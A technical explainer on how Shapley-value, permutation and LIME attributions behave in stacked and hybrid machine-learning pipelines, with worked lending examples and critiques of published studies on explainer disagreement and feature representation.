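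Realistic replacement values can cause problems of their own in text, because a plausible replacement word can carry its own sentiment. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examined why BERT, a neural language model, classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Both random and conditional replacement identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but they often misplaced "plot" and "but". In the review "plot is fun but brief", changing "plot" to "practice" raised the model's probability of a negative review from 3% to 51%, though this is only a single example.

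### When can we trust global Shapley methods?

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) tested two methods that calculate Shapley values for a whole dataset. SAGE divides the model's performance among the features, while Shapley effects divide the variation in its output. The paper used simulated data with known relevant features and checked whether each method ranked those features at the top in 100 random resamples of the data.

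The results depended on how many cases of the rarer class there were per feature. Stability measures how consistently a method selects the same features, and Wallsberger and colleagues consider values above 0.75 excellent.

| Model | Rarer-class cases per feature | SAGE stability | Shapley effects stability | Found all the right features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | Not consistently |
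| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.82 | 0.85 | More often |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.74 | 0.73 | Almost never |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.81 | 0.83 | Most of the time |

Average absolute SHAP values did worse. Even with 200 cases per feature, they rarely identified all the right features for XGBoost. The XGBoost models classified the data almost perfectly, so high accuracy again didn't guarantee a correct explanation.

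If the threshold of 200 applied to the lender's 41 features, the data would have to include 8,200 defaults, or about 122,000 loans at a default rate of 6.7%. But Wallsberger and colleagues didn't test a neural network, so the threshold for one could be quite different. They also told each method how many features to select, which a practitioner wouldn't know. They didn't vary the correlation between features, so the study can't show whether SAGE or Shapley effects remain reliable when features are strongly correlated.

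### Shuffle correlated features together

Grouped permutation gives all the columns in a group the values of the same other row, so they still fit each other. In the table of duplicates, this gives 2 for every model. scikit-learn's permutation importance shuffles one column at a time, but a grouped version is short:

```python
import numpy as np

def grouped_importance(predict, X, y, columns, repeats=30, seed=0):
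    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    base = np.mean((predict(X) - y) ** 2)
    increases = []
    for _ in range(repeats):
        shuffled = X.copy()
        order = rng.permutation(len(X))
        shuffled[:, columns] = X[order][:, columns]
        increases.append(np.mean((predict(shuffled) - y) ** 2) - base)
    return np.mean(increases)
```

`X` is a numerical array and `columns` is a list of column numbers. This remedy takes the least computation because each repetition needs only one pass through the data, but the result doesn't show which feature in the group matters. Rows can still be impossible if a feature in the group is correlated with one outside it, and the user learns very little from a group that covers most of the columns.

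Grouping helps KernelSHAP in the same way. If one column repeats the information in another, it's simpler to drop it before training. Patel dropped a census column that stored education as a number, because the dataset already contained the same information in words.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a value with one that fits the rest of the row. Fisher and colleagues suggested doing this by predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. For example, if an applicant's predicted income is 3,000 a month and the error shuffled in from another applicant is +400, the artificial income is 3,400.

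This can still produce impossible values, such as a negative income. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert each feature to a normal distribution first and convert it back afterwards, which keeps every value within the range of the data. In the ten-feature simulation, the neural networks' importances then almost matched the correct values. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the artificial rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, which may not be true of real data.

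Another approach is to shuffle a feature only among similar rows. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that, with many features, the groups of similar rows have to be wide to contain enough data, so shuffling within them can still produce unrealistic rows.

Conditional importance is also easy to misread. For a linear model with features of variance 1, Hooker and Mentch's results imply

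$$\text{ordinary importance} = 2\beta_j^2, \qquad \text{conditional importance} = 2\beta_j^2\,(1 - R_j^2),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight and $R_j^2$ is the share of its variance that the other features predict. With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, conditional importance is only 19% of the ordinary value. Two identical features both score 0, and a user who dropped both for that reason would lose all of their information.

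For linear models, dividing by $1 - R_j^2$ recovers the ordinary importance. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) extends this kind of conversion to additive models, in which each feature has a separate effect. Neural networks generally aren't additive.

### Refitting without the feature

Training a new network without the feature avoids artificial rows. The feature's importance is the resulting loss of accuracy on real data. Hooker and Mentch found that this method and conditional permutation ranked features similarly for forests, neural networks and linear models. They also tried shuffling the feature's column and retraining on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of inputs the same.

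They compared the second version with ordinary permutation importance in a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals. Temperature looked important when they only shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they also retrained the forest. The other weather and calendar features probably made up for most of the lost information.

Refitting measures whether a feature is necessary for accurate predictions, not how much the existing network uses it. In the duplicate example, even if the existing network relies entirely on $x_1$, a network refitted without $x_1$ can use $x_2$ instead, so refitting gives both features an importance of 0. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing correlated features in pairs, which would show that the target can't be predicted without at least one of them.

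Refitting a neural network takes a lot of computation, and the results vary with the random seed. Removing each of the lender's 41 features in turn and training with five seeds each time takes 205 training runs, plus five with all the features for comparison. Testing every pair as well would add 4,100 runs. A drop in accuracy is evidence that a feature matters only if it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds.

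## What exactly is being explained in a stacked or hybrid pipeline?

Attributions describe only the part of a pipeline that comes after the columns the explainer receives. Those columns can be the raw inputs, the base models' predictions or anything in between, so one decision can have several correct explanations.

Suppose the lender's logistic regression computes the log-odds of default as a constant plus 3 times the tree pipeline's score plus 1 times the network's score. One applicant has a tree score of 0.40 and a network score of 0.50. In the background data, the tree score averages 0.20 and the network score averages 0.10.

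The lender can explain only the last model, the logistic regression. The tree score then gets an attribution of 3 × 0.20 = 0.6, and the network score gets 1 × 0.40 = 0.4. These numbers show how much each base model contributed to the decision, but not why its score was high.

Explaining the whole pipeline from raw inputs shows which facts about the applicant mattered. If a low income added 0.15 to the tree score and high debts added 0.05, the attributions are 0.45 for income, 0.15 for debts, and 0.4 for the account history as a whole.

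Passing attributions backwards, stage by stage, gives both sets of numbers. The lender starts with the attributions for the two scores, 0.6 and 0.4, and divides each among the inputs of the model that produced that score. Income caused three quarters of the rise in the tree score, so it gets three quarters of 0.6, or 0.45. This matches the whole-pipeline result because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the two scores. With most other final models, the backward pass approximates the whole-pipeline result.

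### Which base model, or which measurement?

*Explainable Ensemble Learning for Robust Severity Stratification of Carpal Tunnel Syndrome* (Sahin, Ulutas and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack that grades carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, as mild, moderate or severe. The data on 1,037 patients include the nerve's cross-sectional area, a pain score and the duration of symptoms. Four tree-based models each estimate a probability for every grade. The meta-model receives these probabilities, three more from an extra XGBoost model, and the original features. The stack graded 91% of 305 test cases correctly.

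In Sahin and colleagues' stacked model, permutation importance ranked the probabilities from two base models, CatBoost and LightGBM, highest. SHAP also ranked base-model probabilities highest. Yet they conclude in their abstract that the model relies on nerve area, symptom duration, pain and the bowing of a wrist ligament.

The rankings show which base models the meta-model relies on, not which clinical measurements matter, so they don't support this conclusion. CatBoost may well have relied on nerve area, but an explanation of the meta-model can't confirm it.

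Some clinical features appeared further down. SHAP and LIME shared five of their top 15 features, and Sahin and colleagues list nerve area, weakness and pain among the influential features that both methods found. But a measurement that goes to both the base models and the meta-model affects the result by two routes, and an explanation of the meta-model includes only the direct one. Suppose the final output is $0.8p + 0.1A$, where $A$ is nerve area and $p$ is a base model's prediction, which equals $A$. If $A$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.9. An explanation of the meta-model attributes 0.8 of this to $p$ and 0.1 to $A$, while an explanation of the whole pipeline attributes all 0.9 to $A$.

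Sahin and colleagues also tested how well each feature separates the three grades, and the product of nerve area and pain score separated them best. That result describes the patients' data and doesn't show which features the stack relies on. To test the clinical claim, they could apply the explanation method to the ten recorded features and have the prediction function calculate the squares and products from them.

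*Stacked ensemble-based mutagenicity prediction model using multiple modalities with graph attention network* (2024) goes further by also explaining a base model, but only one. The stack predicts whether a chemical causes genetic mutations. SHAP ranked LightGBM's predictions as the most influential of the base models, and a second SHAP analysis then explained LightGBM alone. A chemical property that raises LightGBM's score might lower another base model's score by more, and so lower the stack's score.

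For some questions, the last model is the right one to explain. *Hierarchical Channel Stacking* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images whose final classifier receives 60 numbers, 20 from each of three depths of an image network. Treating each depth as one feature leaves eight coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values takes almost no time. These values show whether the evidence comes from early, middle or deep layers, which a map of important pixels wouldn't reveal.

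*XStacking* (2025) gives the meta-model the base models' Shapley values as extra inputs. One of these inputs might be income's Shapley value in the tree model, so an attribution to it at least refers to income. But if the tree model combines income with debts, that Shapley value also changes when the debts change. The attribution therefore still isn't the effect of income on the whole pipeline.

### Running everything from the raw inputs

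The wrapper that avoids the StackingClassifier crash also makes it possible to explain the whole pipeline. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) uses one for a credit-risk stack of five different base learners and a neural network, on the grounds that attributions from one base learner would describe a model that doesn't make the decision. A permutation explainer attributed 100 predictions to 17 features, using 200 background rows. At ten cycles per prediction, this takes about 7 million evaluations of the whole stack.

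Scoring a single artificial row also means running 25 base models. The stack splits its training data into five parts and trains each of its five base learners five times, leaving out a different part each time. It then scores the row as it would a new applicant, by averaging the predictions of each learner's five copies.

This design also affects the choice of background data. The meta-model was trained on predictions for rows that were not used to train the base models that made those predictions. If the background rows come from the training data, as they do here, each one was used to train four of the five copies, whose scores may therefore be more confident than those the meta-model was trained on. Background rows that were not used to train any of the base models avoid this problem.

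A whole-pipeline explanation can't locate a fault inside the pipeline. If the lender's history network gave every applicant the same score, the monthly figures would all get attributions of zero. The lender couldn't tell from those zeros whether the network had failed or the meta-model wasn't using its scores, but could find out by checking the scores directly.

### Passing attributions backwards

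Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, introduced G-DeepSHAP, which extends DeepExplainer's backward pass to chains of linear models, tree models and neural networks. For a two-stage pipeline, it works like this:

1. Run the input $x$ and one background row $b$ through the first stage, and record its outputs $h_j(x)$ and $h_j(b)$.
2. Explain the last model with these outputs as its features. This gives each output $h_j$ an attribution $d_j$.
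3. Divide $d_j$ by the change in that output, $h_j(x) - h_j(b)$. If the output didn't change, use zero.
4. Explain each first-stage output from the raw inputs. This gives input $i$ an attribution $c_{ij}$ for output $j$.
5. Multiply and add up:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{d_j}{h_j(x) - h_j(b)}.$$

6. Repeat for every background row and average the results.

This procedure is called the generalised rescale rule. It uses TreeExplainer's method for tree stages, DeepLIFT for neural network stages and an exact formula for linear stages. In a longer chain, it repeats steps 3 to 5 for each earlier stage.

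The attributions always add up to the change in the final output. For each output $j$, the $c_{ij}$ add up to $h_j(x) - h_j(b)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $d_j$. The $d_j$ then add up to the change in the final output.

If every stage is linear, the rule gives exact Shapley values. It is also exact if only the last stage is linear, provided the attributions for the base models are exact. This second case is common, because scikit-learn's default meta-model, a logistic regression, is linear on the log-odds scale. For a two-class stack that passes only probabilities to the meta-model, the calculation takes two lines:

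```python
weights = stack.final_estimator_.coef_[0]
values = sum(w * phi for w, phi in zip(weights, base_attributions))
```

`base_attributions` holds one array per base model, in the order of the stack. The arrays must use the same background rows and explain the probability of the second class, which is what the meta-model receives. If all the base models are trees, TreeExplainer can compute these arrays, and the user gets exact attributions for the stack without KernelSHAP.

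### When the backward pass is only approximate

Suppose the first model computes $a = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the second returns $\max(0, a - 2)$. Moving from the background row (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) raises $a$ from 0 to 3 and the final output from 0 to 1.

With only $x_1$ present, $a$ is 1, and with only $x_2$ present, $a$ is 2, so the final output stays at 0 in both cases. The output changes only when both inputs are present, so each has an exact Shapley value of 0.5.

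The rescale rule divides the final change of 1 by the change of 3 in $a$, which gives 1/3. It then multiplies the first model's attributions, 1 and 2, by 1/3 to get 1/3 and 2/3. These also add up to 1, so the additivity check passes.

Effects that cancel in an intermediate output disappear from the attributions. If $a = x_1 - x_2$ and the final output is $\max(0, a)$, the exact Shapley values for the same input are 0.5 and −0.5. But the rescale rule gives 0 and 0, because $a$ is 0 for both the input and the background row.

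Tree models at the end of a pipeline can cause much larger errors, because their output jumps at each split. Suppose an applicant's income adds 0.50 to a first-stage score and debts subtract 0.49, leaving the score 0.01 above that of a background row. If the final tree splits inside this gap, the probability of default might jump by 0.2. The rule divides 0.2 by 0.01 and multiplies the result by 0.50 for income and −0.49 for debts, which gives attributions of 10 and −9.8. The exact Shapley values are 0.2 for income and 0 for debts.

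An attribution of 10 is impossible for a probability. But if only one of 100 background rows gives attributions of 10 and −9.8, it adds just 0.1 and −0.098 to the averages, and those numbers look plausible. Checking each background row for attributions outside the range from −1 to 1 before averaging can reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues describe G-DeepSHAP as a biased approximation that trades accuracy for speed. They recommend it for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either letting a method with stronger guarantees run to completion or using an interpretable model.

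### A neural network that feeds a tree model

The main test of G-DeepSHAP on a hybrid pipeline used images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise all ten digits, removed its final layer and fed the 100 outputs of the layer before it to a boosted tree model. The tree model classified each digit as zero or not zero, with 99.8% test accuracy.

Chen and colleagues compared G-DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. All four used 100 random images as the background. The preprint, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), reports a budget of 100,000 samples for the model-agnostic methods. The researchers explained five images at a time and repeated the test 20 times with different images.

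To compare the explanations, they took the 10% of pixels with the largest positive attributions, replaced them with their background averages, and measured how much the prediction fell. They did the same for the pixels with the most negative attributions, where the prediction should rise.

| Method | Result of replacing pixels | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| G-DeepSHAP | About as good as IME | Fastest, by a factor of about ten |
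| KernelSHAP | Worse than G-DeepSHAP | Second fastest |
| IME | About as good as G-DeepSHAP | Slower than KernelSHAP |
| LIME | Worse than G-DeepSHAP | Slower than KernelSHAP |

IME has no systematic bias, so its similar score suggests that G-DeepSHAP's approximation did little harm here. But the test measures the combined effect of about 78 pixels, so it can't show whether each pixel's attribution is close to its exact Shapley value. The averaged pixels can also produce images unlike any real digit.

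KernelSHAP agreed with G-DeepSHAP on some images but not others. The preprint suggests that the package's default regularisation could have caused the disagreement. If so, setting `l1_reg=0` might have reduced it. The speed comparison predates newer sampling methods such as Leverage SHAP, so the factor of ten may no longer apply.

The backward pass is particularly useful for looking at both levels. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues combined five neural networks that predict mortality from health survey data. A logistic regression meta-model relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. A tree-based meta-model behaved more strangely, lowering its own prediction when one of those two networks gave a high one. When they passed the attributions back to the raw health data, most of the models looked similarly reasonable, so an explanation based on raw inputs alone would have hidden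 the tree-based model's behaviour.

The last stage can also be the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Chen and colleagues changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of a test set. Attributions for the predictions kept their usual overall shape, which made the mistake hard to spot. Attributions for the loss showed that weight was causing many errors among people who had died, although the mistake wasn't clear among survivors. G-DeepSHAP produced these explanations in about a hundredth of the time that the model-agnostic methods needed.

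### Preprocessing is a stage too

Most pipelines transform the data before it reaches the first model, so the user also has to decide whether to explain the original columns or the transformed ones.

KernelSHAP gives exactly the same attributions whether scaling happens inside the prediction function or beforehand, as long as the user scales both the input and the background rows. Patel proves this for a step that changes one column on its own, and the same argument covers a step that rescales every column separately. Permutation importance doesn't change either, because shuffling a column and then rescaling it gives the same result as rescaling it and then shuffling it.

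One-hot encoding does make a difference, because it turns one feature into several. Suppose a model approves a loan only if income is high, the "owns home" column is 1 and the "rents" column is 0. The applicant meets all three conditions, and the background row, a renter with a low income, meets none. An explanation in terms of the encoded columns gives each of the three 1/3, so housing gets 2/3 in total. An explanation in terms of the original features gives income and housing 1/2 each.

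The common practice of adding up the attributions of encoded columns doesn't generally give the attribution of the original feature. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) proves that the correct value comes from treating the encoded columns as a single player, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls the usual sum "generally not justified and false". *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends Owen values. In the loan example, these are 1/2 for income and 1/4 for each housing column, and the housing columns' values add up to the correct attribution for housing.

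Keeping the encoding inside the prediction function is usually simplest. Patel did this with census data, so the explainers received 12 columns and the model received 106. The same approach works for ratios, products and other columns calculated from several features, because the function recalculates them for every artificial row and they always match the features they came from.

### Putting age into bins

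Changing how a pipeline represents a feature can also change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, replaced a person's exact age with the typical age in one of 12 bins. The model stayed the same, but age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases it moved as many as 20 places. Merging white people and Black people into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero, so a lender could use such choices to hide discrimination.

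Patel's experiment checks how much of such a change comes from noise in the explainer. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. Patel used 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and applied KernelSHAP and LIME to the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

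To measure the noise, Patel ran each explainer several times on the original ages. The attribution for age typically changed by 0.0003 between KernelSHAP runs and by 0.0022 between LIME runs. The table shows the median change from binning divided by this noise, so a value above 1 means binning changed the attribution more than a rerun did.

| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed |
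|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's attributions changed by more than the noise in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. This doesn't make LIME the better choice, because its runs varied more, which makes the same change harder to detect. KernelSHAP's attributions must also add up to the change in the prediction, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb part of that change in its intercept.

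Patel may have underestimated how noisy KernelSHAP is in everyday use, because he or she seems to have used the same 40 background rows throughout. Redrawing them would have added noise. That probably wouldn't change the conclusions drawn from the ratios of 59 and 17, but it might change those drawn from 2.4 and 3.4.

Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. Even with three bins of equal width, the median change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age was about two percentage points of predicted probability. The top three features typically stayed the same, and the median correlation between the full rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979. With the three equal-width bins, however, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people. A bank that reports only the top three reasons may therefore notice no difference, but if it also reports how much age mattered,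 that number could change noticeably.

Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model separated high and low earners almost as well after binning. Depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of people had an unusually large change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age but kept the same predicted class. The explainer wasn't necessarily wrong, because the model did receive a different age. The explanation has to use the same bins as the deployed model.

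### Is a combination harder to explain than its parts?

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., ICML 2025) studies how hard it is to explain models that vote. The table shows the paper's results for exact Shapley values when the features are independent. "Hard" means at least as hard as #SAT, the problem of counting the solutions of a logical formula.

| Model | Exact Shapley values |
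|---|---|
| One decision tree | Fast |
| A few trees that vote | Feasible, but slower with every extra tree |
| Many trees that vote | Hard |
| One linear classifier | Hard, but manageable if its weights are small whole numbers |
| Many linear classifiers that vote | Hard even with small whole-number weights |
| One or more neural networks | Hard |

Combining networks by vote adds no new kind of difficulty, because a single larger network can reproduce the vote. For trees, the number matters more than the size, and shrinking them doesn't help if there are still many. Each possible outcome of a vote corresponds to a combination of leaves, one from each tree. With 32 leaves per tree, three trees have about 33,000 combinations and ten have more than a quadrillion. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

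Some other kinds of explanation become hard to compute with far fewer linear models. For example, finding the smallest set of features that could reverse a decision is easy for one linear classifier but hard for two. Two classifiers can together check whether chosen numbers add up to an exact total, because one can detect totals that are too low and the other can detect totals that are too high. Finding such numbers is the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves efficiently in every case.

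These results are consistent with TreeExplainer's speed on models with hundreds of trees. TreeExplainer can explain the sum of the trees' outputs, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the individual Shapley values, so it can compute them for each tree separately and add them up. This shortcut no longer works when a vote turns the sum into a yes or no.

The appendix to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* extends the hardness results to stacked models whose meta-model can reproduce a majority vote, as trees, linear classifiers and neural networks all can. If the meta-model is a logistic regression, a lender can avoid part of the problem by explaining its log-odds instead of the final yes-or-no decision. The combination step is then easy to explain, but any neural network among the base models may still be hard to explain exactly.

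### When several companies own the pipeline

A bank may feed a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another into its own model. TreeExplainer could show that the credit score was the main reason for a rejection, but that tells the applicant very little. KernelSHAP would need to run all three models on thousands of artificial applicants, and the other companies may not allow it.

The backward pass lets each company keep its model private. The bank explains its own model and sends the attribution for the credit score to the credit company. That company divides the attribution among the inputs to its score and returns the result. The fraud company does the same.

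All three must use the same background rows. The rescale rule works on one background row at a time, so the bank generally has to send a separate attribution for each, which is 100 numbers per applicant with a background of 100 rows. The companies must also match their records for those 100 people, which privacy rules could make difficult.

If the bank's model is linear on the scale being explained, the exchange is much simpler. The credit company can calculate attributions for its score without any information from the bank's model, and the bank then multiplies them by the score's weight in its model.

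Chen and colleagues simulated such a system with data on home-equity loans. A tree model produced a fraud score from three features, a neural network produced a credit score from nine, and the bank's tree model combined both scores with ten features of its own. They explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants and replaced the five features that had the largest positive or negative attributions. G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as the best model-agnostic methods, KernelSHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It performed much better than LIME and was about ten times faster.

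The fraud score and the credit score were among the most important features in the bank's model. The backward pass showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. An applicant can check those facts for errors.

The simulation avoided the practical difficulties because one team had all the data and built all three models. The team also trained the "fraud" model to predict repayment rather than fraud. Real companies would have to agree on background rows, exchange attributions for every applicant and trust one another's calculations. The bank can check that the returned attributions add up to the number it sent, but not that the credit company divided that number correctly.

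## Do different explainers agree about the same model?

Different explainers often disagree about the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. In the survey by Roy and colleagues, disagreement was the most common complaint.

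The interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Four of them compare the top $k$ features by absolute size in two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both.

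The other two measures cover all features, or any subset the user picks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation is, if there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

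These measures can conflict. Suppose one explainer gives six features attributions of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The table compares that explainer with four others, using the top three features and ranking by absolute size.

| How the second explainer differs | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third features have the opposite sign | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
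| Top three features in reverse order | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Bottom three features in reverse order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Third and fourth features swapped | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Rank correlation penalizes a reversal at the top of the list as much as one at the bottom, although only a reversal at the top changes the main reason for a decision. Swapping the third and fourth features gives a correlation of 0.94, yet it is the only change that would alter which three reasons a bank reports. Ranking by signed instead of absolute values lowers the correlation in the first row from 1 to −0.2.

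Feature agreement uses the same calculation as the VSI for LIME, so chance overlap raises it too. Two lists of five features, each picked at random from the same seven, have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

### Six explainers on the same networks

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to several models, including a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. On this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants. KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the seven features, so its sampling noise can't have caused the negative correlations.

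Two pairs of gradient methods always agreed closely. One was the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The other was Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, because the first measures how sensitive the output is to each feature and the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output. For example, for $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 2), the gradients are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.3 and 2, so $x_2$ ranks first.

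The methods disagreed more on news articles, where the features were words and the model was a recurrent network. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both.

On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Both methods hid and showed the same predefined image regions, which removes much of the difference between them. Two of the gradient methods, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001 on the same network.

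### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on a stacked model

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on a system that predicts diabetes from 12 features. The system uses a logistic regression to combine the predictions of a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM.

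The paper's introduction gives 0.1086 as the highest rank correlation between any two methods, but its abstract and results table give 0.2417. Recalculating the correlations from the printed feature ranks supports the lower figure:

| Methods | Correlation in the results table | Correlation from the printed ranks |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| SHAP and permutation importance | −0.46 | −0.45 |
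| LIME and permutation importance | 0.15 | −0.30 |

The paper's p-values also match the recalculated correlations. None of the correlations is statistically significant, which with 12 features would require a value above 0.58 or below −0.58. The 95% confidence interval for 0.11 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate disagreement to fairly good agreement.

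The methods may not have explained the same model. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan write that the methods did, but their published algorithm applies TreeSHAP only to the random forest. The paper reports two different sets of weights for the meta-model, and the forest has the least influence in both. In one set, the forest's weight is negative, so a feature that raised the forest's prediction would lower the stack's.

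The comparison also mixes local and global scores. The LIME ranking comes from 150 test patients and the permutation ranking from all 70,736, while the paper does not report how many patients the SHAP ranking used. The SHAP and LIME scores are all positive, which suggests they are averages of absolute attributions. The permutation scores measure lost accuracy.

Missing data explains some of the differences. Two blood-sugar measurements were missing for 72% of patients, and the researchers filled the gaps with the median. Shuffling these columns mostly replaces the median with itself, so permutation importance ranked the two measurements seventh and eleventh. LIME varies the values whether or not a patient has a real measurement, and it ranked them first and third.

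High blood pressure ranked first with SHAP, eighth with LIME and last with permutation importance. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan suggest that SHAP captured its interaction with high cholesterol, and that correlated features compensated when permutation importance shuffled the blood pressure column. They also attribute the gap to filled-in values, but blood pressure was missing for only 28% of patients, not the 72% they give. A difference in models could equally explain the gap. Checking this would require running all three methods on the whole stack with the same patients.

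### Different calculations of Shapley values

In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) compared more closely related methods, all of which calculate or estimate Shapley values. For each of ten proteins, they trained models to predict whether a molecule is active against it. They represented each molecule as a row of 2,048 ones and zeros that recorded which small chemical structures it contained. They then explained each model with KernelSHAP and a model-specific method.

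| Model | Model-specific method | Type of calculation | Agreement with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | Exact | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Feedforward network | DeepSHAP | Approximate | Not significant |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | SVERAD | Exact | Not significant |
| Support vector machine, Tanimoto kernel | SVETA | Exact | Not significant |

Poor models can't explain the disagreement, because all four types classified the molecules almost perfectly.

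Estimation error is the most likely cause of the disagreement on the neural network. With 2,048 features, KernelSHAP samples 6,144 coalitions by default, a tiny fraction of the total. DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer, is also approximate. Nobody has exact values for this network, so we can't tell which method was less accurate.

The support vector machines classify a molecule by its similarity to certain training molecules, which they calculate with a formula called the kernel. SVERAD and SVETA calculate Shapley values from the kernel itself and don't need background rows, whereas KernelSHAP fills in absent features from training data. The two approaches can therefore have different correct answers, even with unlimited sampling.

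SVERAD and SVETA also explain log-odds, while users often give KernelSHAP a function that returns probabilities. This difference in scale probably isn't enough to remove the correlation. Suppose there is one background row, and feature A always gives a higher output than feature B when added to the same coalition. Converting log-odds to probabilities doesn't change which output is higher, so A gets the larger attribution on both scales. Two features can change order between the scales only if which one gives the higher output varies between coalitions.

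KernelSHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.94 between the two support vector machines, and correlations of 0.74 and 0.76 between those machines and the neural network. KernelSHAP's results for different models were closer to each other than to another method's results for the same model. This may be because the models learned similar functions, but a bias in how KernelSHAP samples coalitions could produce the same pattern.

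Lamens and Bajorath also removed the lowest-ranked features and retrained the models. Accuracy was stable until about 2,000 of the 2,048 features had been removed, whichever method had ranked them. All the methods had found useful features, so this test couldn't show which method's individual attributions were right.

### How much do explanations change when the input changes slightly?

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, define robustness as the average rank correlation between the explanation of an input $x$ and the explanations of similar inputs:

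$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde x \in N}\rho\bigl(e(x),\, e(\tilde x)\bigr).$$

Here $e$ is the explainer and $N$ is a set of slightly altered copies of $x$ for which the model predicts the same class. To keep the copies realistic, they move each numerical value about 5% of the way towards a real case from a neighbouring cluster. They applied LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT to the same neural network on each dataset and reported robustness as a percentage:

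| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17.8 | 13.5 | 85.0 |
| Bank | 33.1 | 10.3 | 78.7 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 22.8 | 9.3 | 84.2 |
| Cancer | 56.1 | 17.3 | 98.4 |
| White wine | 54.0 | 36.1 | 93.0 |

DeepLIFT scores far higher than LIME and SHAP, but sampling noise lowers the LIME and SHAP scores. DeepLIFT doesn't sample, so this noise doesn't affect it. If the noise has the same variance as the true attributions, two runs on an unchanged input have an expected correlation of only about 0.5. Running LIME and SHAP several times on the unchanged input would show how much of their low scores comes from noise.

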